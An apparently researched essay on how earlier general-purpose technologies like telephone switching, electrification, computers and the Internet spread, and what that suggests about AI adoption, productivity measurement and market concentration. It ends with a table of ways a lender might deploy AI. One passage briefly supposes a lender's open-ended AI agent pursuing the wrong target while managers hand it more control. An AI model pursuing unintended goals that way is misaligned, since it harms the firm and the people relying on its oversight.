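Connecting two telephones looks like a small job compared with rebuilding a factory. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, handled that job for most of the twentieth century and had every advantage in automating it. Its operators connected calls by hand at switchboards. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators were more than half of its workforce.

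Hand switching became unmanageable as cities grew. Among *n* subscribers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for a town with 100 telephones and about 5 billion for a city with 100,000. Switchboards became bottlenecks, and service got worse. Company records show that AT&T understood the problem in the 1900s and was already testing automatic equipment.

Yet AT&T took decades to adopt mechanical switching, which was invented in 1889. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. To explain the delay, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, combined company archives with a mathematical model of a firm's tasks and a statistical study of how AT&T's workforce changed in local markets as it introduced the machines.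 AT&T was a useful case because the common explanations for slow adoption do not fit it. The company had plenty of capital, capable managers and enormous scale, and it made its own equipment.

Feigenbaum and Gross explain the first thirty years by the operator's connection to nearly everything else the company did. Hand switching had shaped AT&T's equipment, prices, accounting, billing and dealings with customers. If operators wrote the slips used for billing, for example, a machine that only connected calls would leave the billing office with nothing to work from. Subscribers would also need telephones with dials and would have to be taught to use them. Feigenbaum and Gross call a task that interacts with all the others an integral task. Automating one can make a firm less productive unless the rest of the firm changes too. AT&T adapted both the machines and the business before it started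 automating, and the new exchanges needed a different mix of staff, with more managers and service inspectors.

The later delay had a simpler economic cause. The machines kept costs from rising steeply as a market grew, which mattered a lot in a large city but very little in a village. Many Americans were served by small exchanges, so AT&T extended the system gradually as the equipment improved and local markets grew.

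"Ninety years" is therefore slightly misleading about the pace. In a separate study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross report that AT&T mechanised over half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940. Once the company was ready, most of the change took about as long as the main phase of electrification, though many small exchanges took longer. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, and Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation, if anything, encouraged it to invest in machinery, since it could use the investment to justify higher rates. But AT&T had little reason to fear that a rival would automate first, so a competitive industry might have moved sooner.

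The same study measured the effect on workers by comparing American cities that automated their telephone exchanges at different times. Telephone operation had been among the most common jobs for American women, and automation eliminated most of these jobs. It did not reduce overall employment among the young women who entered the labour market afterwards. This suggests that cities could absorb new workers, but it is weaker evidence about women who had already spent twenty years at a switchboard, who could have done much worse than school-leavers choosing their first job.

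### Robots, scanners and tax returns

Factories still needed to reorganise work when they adopted computers. General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on robots, computer-controlled machinery and new plants in the 1980s, but it did much less to change how its people worked, and the results disappointed. Its joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, did better with fairly ordinary equipment. Many of its workers had worked for General Motors in the same building, and the main change was that Toyota's managers organised the work. The two companies' cars also differed in how easy they were to build, so organisation may not explain the whole difference in results.

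Feigenbaum and Gross find the same difficulty outside factories. Barcode scanners replaced some of the cashier's labour in shops that adopted them in the 1970s, but to get the full benefit, the shops needed new inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on their packaging. The US Internal Revenue Service had to make changes across the agency when computers took over processing tax returns.

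Some technologies don't require such wide changes. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly wherever it suited local conditions, because they could plant it much as they had planted the old kind. Automatic washing machines replaced laundering by hand without changing the rest of the household. AI has uses of both sorts. A bank can add a program that flags suspicious payments to a process it already has. The loan app described earlier is harder to introduce, because a lender that wants to make offers within seconds must also change how it checks identity and who is responsible for a bad loan. So even if electricity is a good guide to AI, its history does not imply that every use will spread at the same speed.

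### Motors everywhere, power from a few places

Around 1900, manufacturers with electric motors usually generated their own power, but as motors spread throughout the factory, they increasingly bought it from utilities. Utilities powered 36 percent of the motor capacity in American factories in 1909, 57 percent in 1919 and 64 percent in 1929. According to Devine's figures for the whole country, including railways and mines, utilities had about 40 percent of generating capacity in 1907, 58 percent in 1917 and 77 percent in 1929.

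The main cause was the steam turbine. Turbines got cheaper per unit of power as they got bigger, much more than steam engines did, so a large station could supply power more cheaply than a factory's own plant. Turbines grew from a tenth of the utilities' capacity in 1902 to more than two-thirds in 1927. Alternating current let one station serve distant customers. To keep such stations busy, utilities needed many customers with different hours of demand, and one way to get them was to buy neighbouring utilities, as Samuel Insull did as president of the Commonwealth Edison Company. David and Wright add that political changes freed utilities from most regulation by towns and cities, and helped capital flow into holding companies that ran whole regional networks.

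The percentages measure how much generation moved out of the factory, not how few companies owned it. Manufacturers also kept their own power plants, and their generating capacity grew almost fortyfold between 1899 and 1929. But the utilities, which had started from a larger base, added about four times as much capacity, and generation was clearly shifting to them. A mill owner in 1929 decided where every motor went and what it did, but probably had only one company to buy current from.

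AI could follow the same pattern, with many firms running their own services on models from a few suppliers, though that depends on what models cost to build and copy. Like a utility, a company that supplies a foundation model could raise its price or cut off the supply. It can also change how the model behaves in every business that uses it, sometimes with a single update, whereas a utility could not alter how a lathe cut metal.

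## What did computers and the Internet show?

American firms spent the 1970s and 1980s buying computers, yet output per hour grew much more slowly in those decades than it had in the 1960s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*, the line comes from the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July that year. Economists call the mismatch the productivity paradox. As in the electrified factories, the gains came after a long delay, but with computers they faded within about a decade.

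### Growth rates since 1960

This table gives average annual growth, in percent, for American businesses outside farming, as calculated by the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Period | Output per hour | Part due to more capital per hour | Part due to multifactor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
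| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Multifactor productivity is another name for total factor productivity. A small remainder of the growth in output per hour comes from changes in workers' skills and experience. The differences between periods look minor, but output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and in about 63 years at 1.1 percent.

Computers can hardly have caused the first slowdown, which began around 1973, when few firms relied on them. The puzzle was why so much investment in them did so little to reverse it. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) reviews the usual explanations, the first of which is that computers were only a small share of the economy's capital. In standard growth accounting, the contribution of a type of equipment to growth is its share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of its stock. If computers earn 1 percent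 of national income and their stock grows by 20 percent a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth, which is easy to miss. At 4 percent of income, they would add 0.8 points. On this explanation, computers would noticeably raise growth once firms owned enough of them, even if firms did not reorganise.

The revival partly fits. After 1997 the contribution from capital nearly doubled, but multifactor productivity more than doubled, which a bigger stock of machines cannot explain. The revival also began a little earlier than the table suggests. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*, output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year in 1990–95 and 2.5 percent in 1995–2000. By March 2000 Solow had changed his mind and said that computers were now visible in the statistics, according to a *New York Times* interview that a reader quotes on Stand-Up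 Economist.

Five years later, the boom was over. The Bureau estimates that American businesses lost $10.9 trillion in output to the slowdown, or $95,000 per worker, and says economists still cannot fully explain why growth slowed. The 2008 financial crisis probably made the slowdown worse but did not start it, since growth had already dropped below its long-term average in 2006.

One possibility is that the boom was never going to last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a temporary boost to growth. Better lighting made workers more productive, so growth rose while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, output stayed higher but growth returned to its old rate. A general-purpose technology should raise growth for longer, because it keeps improving and its users keep inventing. Baily and colleagues count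 both the computer and the Internet as general-purpose technologies. But they note that productivity growth stayed modest while smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning matured, which they think should temper expectations of another boom. Growth has since picked up somewhat, to 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

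### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) attributes the delay to how statisticians count complementary investment. The national accounts record a new warehouse as output, but they mostly leave out the lasting value a firm gets when it pays people to redesign its ordering process and retrain its staff.

Their accounting identity sets everything the economy produces equal to what it pays to labour and capital:

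*pC* + *zI* + (*λ* − *z*)*I* = *wN* + *rK*

The first two terms are the output that statisticians record, made up of consumer goods *C* at price *p* and capital goods *I* at market price *z*. The right side covers *N* workers paid a wage *w* and capital *K* with a rental cost *r*. The term in brackets is the uncounted investment, which depends on *λ*, the value to the firm of a unit of new capital once it is up and running. Suppose a firm buys a computer for $1,000 and spends $2,000 teaching people to use it, and the result is worth what it cost. Then *z* is $1,000, *λ* is $3,000, and $2,000 of investment is missing from the accounts.

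Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years it moves ten of them to reorganising the business around a new technology, and this work is worth as much as the goods they would otherwise have made. In the third year all 100 are back in production, and because of the reorganisation they make 5 percent more than they did before it began.

| Year | Workers making goods | Recorded output | Uncounted investment | Recorded output per worker |
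|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10.0 million | None | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $10.5 million | None | $105,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent and later rises by almost 17 percent, so a graph of it looks roughly like the letter J. Both movements are misleading. In the first two years the left side of the identity is 9 + 1 = 10, so the firm is producing as much as ever. In the third year it is using a $2 million asset that the statisticians do not know about. If the extra $500,000 a year is only a normal return on that asset, the firm's true total factor productivity never changed.

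In a whole economy, firms start investing at different times, and the error in measured growth depends on how fast the new investment is growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that statisticians understate productivity growth by the product of three numbers: the uncounted investment per dollar of recorded investment, the share of recorded investment in output, and the growth rate of investment minus that of the capital stock. With $2 uncounted per dollar, an investment share of 2 percent and a growth difference of 10 percentage points, the understatement is 2 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If investment later grows more slowly than the stock, statisticians overstate productivity growth instead. If the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though firms still make uncounted investments.

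To estimate the uncounted part, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values, reasoning that investors will pay for a valuable asset even if it is missing from the balance sheet. They found that each dollar of research and development capital was associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value. But research spending had grown so steadily that correcting for it hardly changed measured productivity. Correcting for software made the biggest difference, but they lacked the data to run the same test on it. They mostly assumed $10 of value per dollar of software, a little below an earlier estimate of about $12 for computers. In the revised version of the paper, they conclude that American total factor productivity was 11.3 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017.

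This is a large correction, but it does not explain the slowdown after 2004, because most of the gap had opened by then. Firms were making uncounted investments during the boom too. In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the correction increases the slowdown from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points a year. American causes alone cannot explain the slowdown either. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides based on the same research, Syverson (2022) points out that 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, slowed after 2004.

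The stock-market method has a weakness that matters for technology companies. It assumes that firms are competitive, so it attributes a company's extra value to hidden assets and the costs of installing new capital. But investors will also pay more for a company that dominates its market and can charge high prices, so some of the $10 may reflect market power.

The J-curve is also easy to misuse in forecasts. If the ten workers spend their two years on a system that nobody ends up using, recorded output in those years is the same as if the system had succeeded. So a dip in productivity after firms adopt AI would not be evidence of a coming boom, though it would be compatible with one.

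### How packets find their way

The revival after 1995 coincided with the spread of the Internet, which is probably the best working example of Arthur's intelligence without a controller. To send a 3-megabyte photograph, a computer cuts it into about 2,000 packets, labels each with the destination address, and passes them to a router. This is a machine that reads the address on each packet and forwards it to a neighbouring router, which does the same. Packets from one photograph may take different routes. The receiving computer puts them back in order, and the sender resends any that went missing.

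The routers have to work out which neighbour to use. In one of the simplest methods, each router regularly sends its neighbours a list of destinations and its own distance from each. A router that receives these lists adds the distance to each neighbour and picks the smallest total:

distance to destination = minimum over neighbours of (distance to neighbour + distance the neighbour reports)

Suppose a router in Madrid can reach Oslo through Paris or London. Paris is 12 milliseconds away and reports a further 20 to Oslo, while London is 15 away and reports a further 25. The totals are 32 and 40, so the Madrid router sends its packets through Paris. Then a digger cuts a cable north of Paris, and the Paris router finds a longer route and reports 45. The total through Paris is now 57, so the Madrid router switches to London. It has no map of Europe and no information about the cut cable, but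 the traffic still gets to Oslo.

In real networks, many routers do keep a map of their own company's network. Routers at different companies exchange lists of the networks a packet would cross, and operators set their routers to favour some neighbours because of price or contract as well as distance. Still, no central office plans the routes. The network as a whole meets Arthur's definition of intelligence, though the Madrid router could not have found the route by itself.

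The Internet has a narrow kind of intelligence. It can send traffic around a broken cable, but people have to decide to lay a new one. People also wrote the common rules and run the central registries that hand out addresses. Routers rely on the routes that other routers announce, which can cause trouble. In February 2008, Pakistan's state telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally announced worldwide that it was the best route to the site. Routers elsewhere accepted the announcement, and many users couldn't reach YouTube for about two hours, until engineers corrected the routes.

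### A few companies on an open network

Anyone with an Internet connection can start an online shop or search engine without permission from the companies that carry the traffic. Many people have, but a few firms ended up with most of the business in several of the biggest services.

A US federal court found in August 2024 that Google had handled nearly 90 percent of American search queries in 2020, and almost 95 percent of those on mobile devices. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2020 that Google had more than 90 percent of British search advertising. That year, a US congressional subcommittee put Amazon's share of sales through American online marketplaces at about 65 to 70 percent. Cloud computing, in which firms rent computers and software over the Internet, is less dominated by a single firm. The British authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each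 had 30 to 40 percent of what UK customers spent on it.

These shares depend on how the market is defined. Amazon has a much smaller share of all retail sales than of marketplace sales, and the search figures predate chatbots, which now answer some of the questions people used to ask Google. But even with generous allowances for this, these markets are far more concentrated than one would expect from the open network they run on.

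Each service became concentrated for its own reasons, none of which required a change in how routers forward packets. Buyers go to the marketplace with the most sellers, and sellers follow the buyers. A search engine with more users has more evidence about which results people find useful. Google also paid to be the default on phones and browsers, spending more than $26 billion in 2021, according to evidence in the American case. A cloud company needs enormous data centres, and its customers find it expensive to move their data and rewrite their software for a rival.

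People arguing about AI often confuse two meanings of "decentralised". The word can describe a system's architecture, when many parts each do some of the work and no single part directs the rest, or its control, when many independent owners share it. Google's search engine runs on a vast number of machines in data centres around the world and keeps working if any one of them fails, but one company controls them all. The card network Visa was close to the opposite for much of its history. It authorised payments through a shared central system, but thousands of competing banks jointly owned the network until it became an ordinary company in the late 2000s.

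On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia knocked out apps, games and some banking services in many countries. The Internet's routers still worked, but many of the affected businesses rented their computers from Amazon.

Arthur's prediction that public components would limit the advantage of large firms would have been half right for the Internet. The public, free rules for sending packets let new firms reach customers all over the world, but they also let the most successful of those firms grow very large. If AI services come to exchange messages through open protocols, many firms will be able to take part, but this alone will not prevent most of them from depending on one supplier.

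### What earlier technologies cannot test

Baily and colleagues list sixteen examples of general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the Internet. None of them takes a broad goal from a person and works out the steps. An electric motor turns whatever its owner connects to it. Computers come closer, since a chess program chooses its moves and a router chooses the next stop for a packet, but programmers decide in advance what kind of choice each can make. A router will not respond to heavy traffic by leasing another cable. Working animals may come closest to an exception. A sheepdog decides for itself how to get behind the flock, but nobody can quickly make many copies of a good sheepdog or give it work as different as managing a warehouse.

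Past technologies can help researchers forecast how quickly AI will spread and how concentrated it will become, because earlier cases differed in both respects and researchers can study why. But researchers cannot use these cases to test whether goal-directed systems will matter in the economy, because no past general-purpose technology was goal-directed in this sense.

People who expect AI to spread gradually can reply that the gap in the record does not matter, because institutions, not technology, set the pace in every past case. Mill owners waited for their old buildings to wear out, AT&T had to rebuild its billing, and firms took years to reorganise around computers. On this view, a lender with an AI agent will face the same kinds of delay, so it will move at about the same speed as a lender with a better spreadsheet.

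This is a serious argument about the speed of adoption, but "every past case" is too strong. Cheaper power and better telephone exchanges also helped determine that speed, and hybrid corn met little institutional delay. Institutions slow a technology more when it requires them to change more.

Past reorganisations were also slow because people had to do nearly all the work, some of which agents might be able to do. The invented firm with 100 workers spent twenty worker-years on its reorganisation. If agents rewrote the software and training material, and two people supervised them for one year, recorded output would dip by 2 percent for a year instead of 10 percent for two. That saving is speculative, and agents would not shorten every kind of delay. A customer may want to see several years of good results before trusting a new lender, and a regulator may take just as long to read an application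 even if an agent wrote it quickly. The historical record can't be used to estimate how much of the usual delay is work that agents could do, because no earlier technology could do it.

The reply also covers only the speed of adoption. Slow institutions would help by giving a lender more time to notice that its agent was pursuing the wrong target. But they would not stop the lender from eventually giving the agent its whole loan book if managers found that the agent made more money than the fixed services.

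## Is AI spreading as earlier general-purpose technologies did?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan make the best-known case that institutions will set the pace for AI too. They compare AI to electricity and the Internet and predict that its transformative effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful technologies, and not like a new species. The word does not mean minor, since they call electricity normal too.

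### Four stages, each with its own delays

The essay divides progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider growth in use, which can require new laws and new ways of organising firms. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives AI code editors as an example of a product and people making simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, adds that the later stages depend on progress in the earlier ones.

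For the loan app, the invention is a model that can read a bank statement, and the innovation is the app. A lender adopts the app by signing a contract for it, and diffusion includes the retraining and regulatory approval that follow.

Turning a method into a product can be slow when mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more conditions and collect more data, but it took them over two decades because they could not let cars learn by crashing. Test results can also be misleading. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor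 had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in the tests partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, which they take as evidence that diffusion lags far behind invention. Some of this apparent lag may instead reflect a preference for simple formulas, since an official can explain them to the people affected.

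Kapoor and Narayanan say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Record benchmark scores and disappointing models are therefore not evidence for or against their thesis. They admit that many readers find it almost tautological. The claim that diffusion takes "decades, not years" is easier to test.

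### How many people, and for how many hours?

In August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent within three years. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most people used generative AI rarely, and that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The study behind these figures put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which fits a simple formula:

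gain in productivity = share of hours with AI × gain per hour with AI

At the top of the range, 3.5 percent of hours times a 25 percent gain per hour gives an overall gain of 0.875 percent. If the share of hours rose to 20 percent, the overall gain would be 5 percent, even with no new users. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to economic effects without data on how much they use AI.

The *guide* sums this up as "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically for questions that needed one, and use of these models rose dramatically. This example partly undercuts the argument,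 because OpenAI removed the delay by redesigning the product, and users did not have to change their habits.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are useless without friends on them, and Netflix charged for a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work. The *guide* adds that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later, so growth slowed after curious people had tried it. Growth later picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

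### How many firms?

In 2017, only 2.8 percent of American firms were using or testing machine learning, about half as many as were using or testing touchscreens for customers, according to Census Bureau data in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021).

The Bureau later began asking firms every two weeks whether they had used AI to produce goods or services. About 4 percent said yes in the autumn of 2023 and about 10 percent two years later. In late 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function, including marketing and accounts, and the share jumped, mostly because of the new wording. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share answering yes to the new question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If it keeps rising at that rate, half of American firms will be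 using AI in about 2031. The survey counts all firms equally regardless of size, so a bakery with five employees has the same weight as a bank with 50,000.

Large firms are further along. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey (August 2026), found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. This could be the low part of a J-curve, or the spending could be doing little for profits. Both figures also depend on what managers counted as an agent or a profit effect.

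The table compares AI with two earlier technologies in the United States. The historical figures for homes come from the Census Bureau and the Commerce Department.

| What the share measures | Starting point | Later share | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for factory machinery supplied by electric motors | First motors, 1883 | 25% in 1909 | 26 years |
| Homes with electricity | Edison's first central station, 1882 | 35% in 1920 | 38 years |
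| Homes with Internet access | First popular graphical browser, 1993 | 42% in 2000 | 7 years |
| Adults using generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 40% in 2024 | Under 2 years |
| Firms using AI for any function | ChatGPT, 2022 | 22% in 2026 | Under 4 years |

The comparison exaggerates how much faster AI appears to have spread. Homes had to be wired before people could use electric lights, whereas ChatGPT reached people through phones and computers they already owned. The starting dates are also debatable. Engineers connected the first computers of the Internet's predecessor in 1969, and counting from then would lengthen the Internet's figure from seven years to 31. Firms were also using machine learning long before ChatGPT.

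The first row measures electricity's share of factory power. The closest equivalent for AI is its share of work hours, which was between 0.5 and 3.5 percent in 2024. Electric motors took 16 years to reach 5 percent of factory power, so AI may be ahead of electricity even on this stricter measure. If the true share was near 0.5 percent, however, AI had barely started to spread.

### Revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion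 at the end of July 2026.

None of these figures is audited. The first two come from OpenAI's finance chief, and the two for 2026 come from unnamed sources. Annualised revenue is a projection, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds what a growing company has earned over the past year.

Even if the figures are right, they measure what customers pay, not what they gain. Revenue can multiply while the number of customers grows slowly, for example if a few software companies let agents run all day. $70 billion is only about 0.2 percent of American output, although many of OpenAI's customers are abroad. The growth is evidence against the idea that firms are only experimenting, because few companies keep spending more on a tool that nobody uses.

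### A company that set out to double its output

Software development is a good place to test how quickly firms can benefit from AI, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within twelve months. The officer chose to measure productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging.

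The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They could not simply compare AI users with other developers, because the early adopters had already been far more productive. So they compared each developer with his or her own earlier record, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to allow for anything else that affected the whole company. Their basic equation was:

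log(*y*) = *α* + *β*₁ × Adopted + *β*₂ × Post + error

Here *y* is the number of pull requests a developer wrote in a month, and *α* is a separate constant for each developer that accounts for lasting differences in skill or role. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer used an AI tool and 0 otherwise, and "Post" marks the period after the announcement. A *β*₁ of about 0.11 corresponds to a 12 percent rise.

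The announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with practice, and the company approached its target only in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Gains were largest in newer codebases and almost absent in old ones, much as separate electric motors went mainly into new factories.

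Reviewing did not speed up in the same way. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers later reversed about as many changes as before, which is reassuring, though some faults take longer to appear.

Ten months is very quick by the standards of mill owners or AT&T. But He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, because this company was keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it. They also cannot measure the effect exactly, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

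More pull requests need not mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. If a task takes a fraction *f* of the work on a product and becomes *s* times as fast, output rises to

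1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times its old level. Suppose coding is a third of the work of a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing the details with customers. Coding that is 2.8 times as fast then raises releases by 27 percent. Even instant coding would raise them by only 50 percent, because two-thirds of the work would take as long as ever.

This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that gains shrink between a new capability and its economic effect. But the limit depends on the two-thirds figure, and it would rise if AI also learned to test software and talk to customers. The lack of extra downloads reflects a different limit, which is that people have only so much time for new apps.

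### Attackers do not have to wait

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts much of the economic case in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He thinks bubbles, monopolies and early safety failures would be normal too, since railways, oil and coal mining went through them.

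But Thompson finds the argument less comforting about AI's dangers. He worries that AI has abilities its developers did not foresee, including some that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that these abilities could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that they had never relied on slow diffusion to limit misuse. An attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. A criminal who uses AI to find a flaw in a hospital's computers does not have to retrain staff or rebuild a billing system first. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for safety depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

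They give automated bug-finding tools as a precedent. For years these tools have been better than people at finding some flaws, and anyone can download them for free, but defenders used them too and software became more secure. By contrast, they expect restrictions on AI models to help for only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones.

Defenders, however, usually do have to wait for their organisations to adopt new tools. Before a hospital can install a defence, it needs a budget, a supplier and a night when it can switch off its systems. The slow diffusion that protects jobs could therefore help attackers, at least for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk and that the transition will not be smooth by default.

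### Does AI deserve the label?

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI meets all three criteria for a general-purpose technology: wide use, continual improvement and further invention by users. They also compare it to the microscope, which made research more efficient. The evidence is strongest for continual improvement. AI has uses in nearly every industry, but the 22 percent of firms using it is well short of wide use. Users have clearly begun to invent products with it, such as AI code editors, but the economic value of these inventions is still hard to measure.

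Vannuccini and Prytkova reached a different answer in 2021. Drawing on earlier work, they distinguished a technology with many uses from one that is widely used. AI had many uses, but AI-related jobs made up no more than 2.4 percent of job advertisements in any American industry in 2019. They also argued that AI fails the test of uniqueness, because most firms could do the same work in another way.

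Part of this argument is out of date. Vannuccini and Prytkova described neural networks as tied to the task they perform, which is no longer true of foundation models, and the share of firms using AI has since grown several times over. The uniqueness test also looks too strict. A factory in 1900 could run well on steam, so the electric motor would have failed the test too. But Vannuccini and Prytkova's distinction is still useful, because AI's many uses account for only a small share of working hours.

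Some researchers prefer to call AI a large technical system, meaning a network of equipment, firms and rules that work together. AI depends on chips, data and algorithms, and different groups of customers drive improvements in different parts. Carmakers want low-power chips, while drug companies want medical data and algorithms that people can understand. An improvement in one part may help little until the others improve too.

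The new label still allows comparisons with electricity, since the historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea by studying electric power networks. But it shifts the focus from the motor, which is a good guide to how factories reorganised, to the grid, which is more useful for understanding who ended up controlling the supply.

Some historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a very useful category. David and Wright, whose own work treats electricity as a leading example, worried that the lists of such technologies had grown so long that the concept was being applied too loosely. The economic historian Alexander Field titled a 2008 paper *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* Vannuccini and Prytkova note that researchers have applied the label to 3D printing, carbon nanotubes and a technique for recombining DNA, and the list that Baily and colleagues use includes writing and lean production.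 Writing took thousands of years to reach most people, so we can infer little about how fast a technology will spread from its place on such a list.

### Pace and agency

Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's critics object more to the word "normal" than to the pace they predict. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) focuses on how large the changes from superintelligent AI could be. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades to systems that can substitute for people in much of what they do. The post argues that "normal" is the wrong word if this interpretation is right. Even if the change takes thirty years, the economy could still end up full of agents.

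In the *guide*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Their case that AI will remain a tool under human control therefore needs evidence other than adoption figures.

Fast adoption does not show that AI works as an agent either. The *guide* cites a survey in which a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but the survey counted software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The Census Bureau's question has the same limitation, because a lender answers yes whether it uses AI to transcribe phone calls or has an agent set its interest rates.

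## Do businesses run AI as fixed workflows or as agents?

Most businesses that say they run agents have fixed most of the steps in advance. Programming is the main exception, because many programmers now hand whole jobs to AI systems that work out the steps themselves. The evidence comes mainly from surveys of developers and from AI companies' own records. It is thinner than the evidence on adoption, partly because firms use "agent" for almost anything that contains a language model.

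### From one model call to an agent with a loan book

A lender could use the same foundation model in all five of these ways.

| Design | Who chooses the steps | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Single model call | A person | A loan officer pastes in a bank statement, and the model lists the applicant's income and regular spending |
| Fixed workflow | Programmers, in advance | Checks on identity, income and credit run in a set order, and code looks up the interest rate |
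| Orchestrator | A central model, within one job | An applicant earns money in two countries, so the central model orders a translation and a tax calculation before the usual checks |
| Agent with a bounded task | The agent, until the job is done | An agent investigates one disputed application however it likes, then recommends yes or no |
| Agent with an open-ended goal | The agent, for as long as it runs | An agent profitably increases the total amount out on loan |

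The two agents both choose their own steps, but the first one finishes and the second never does.

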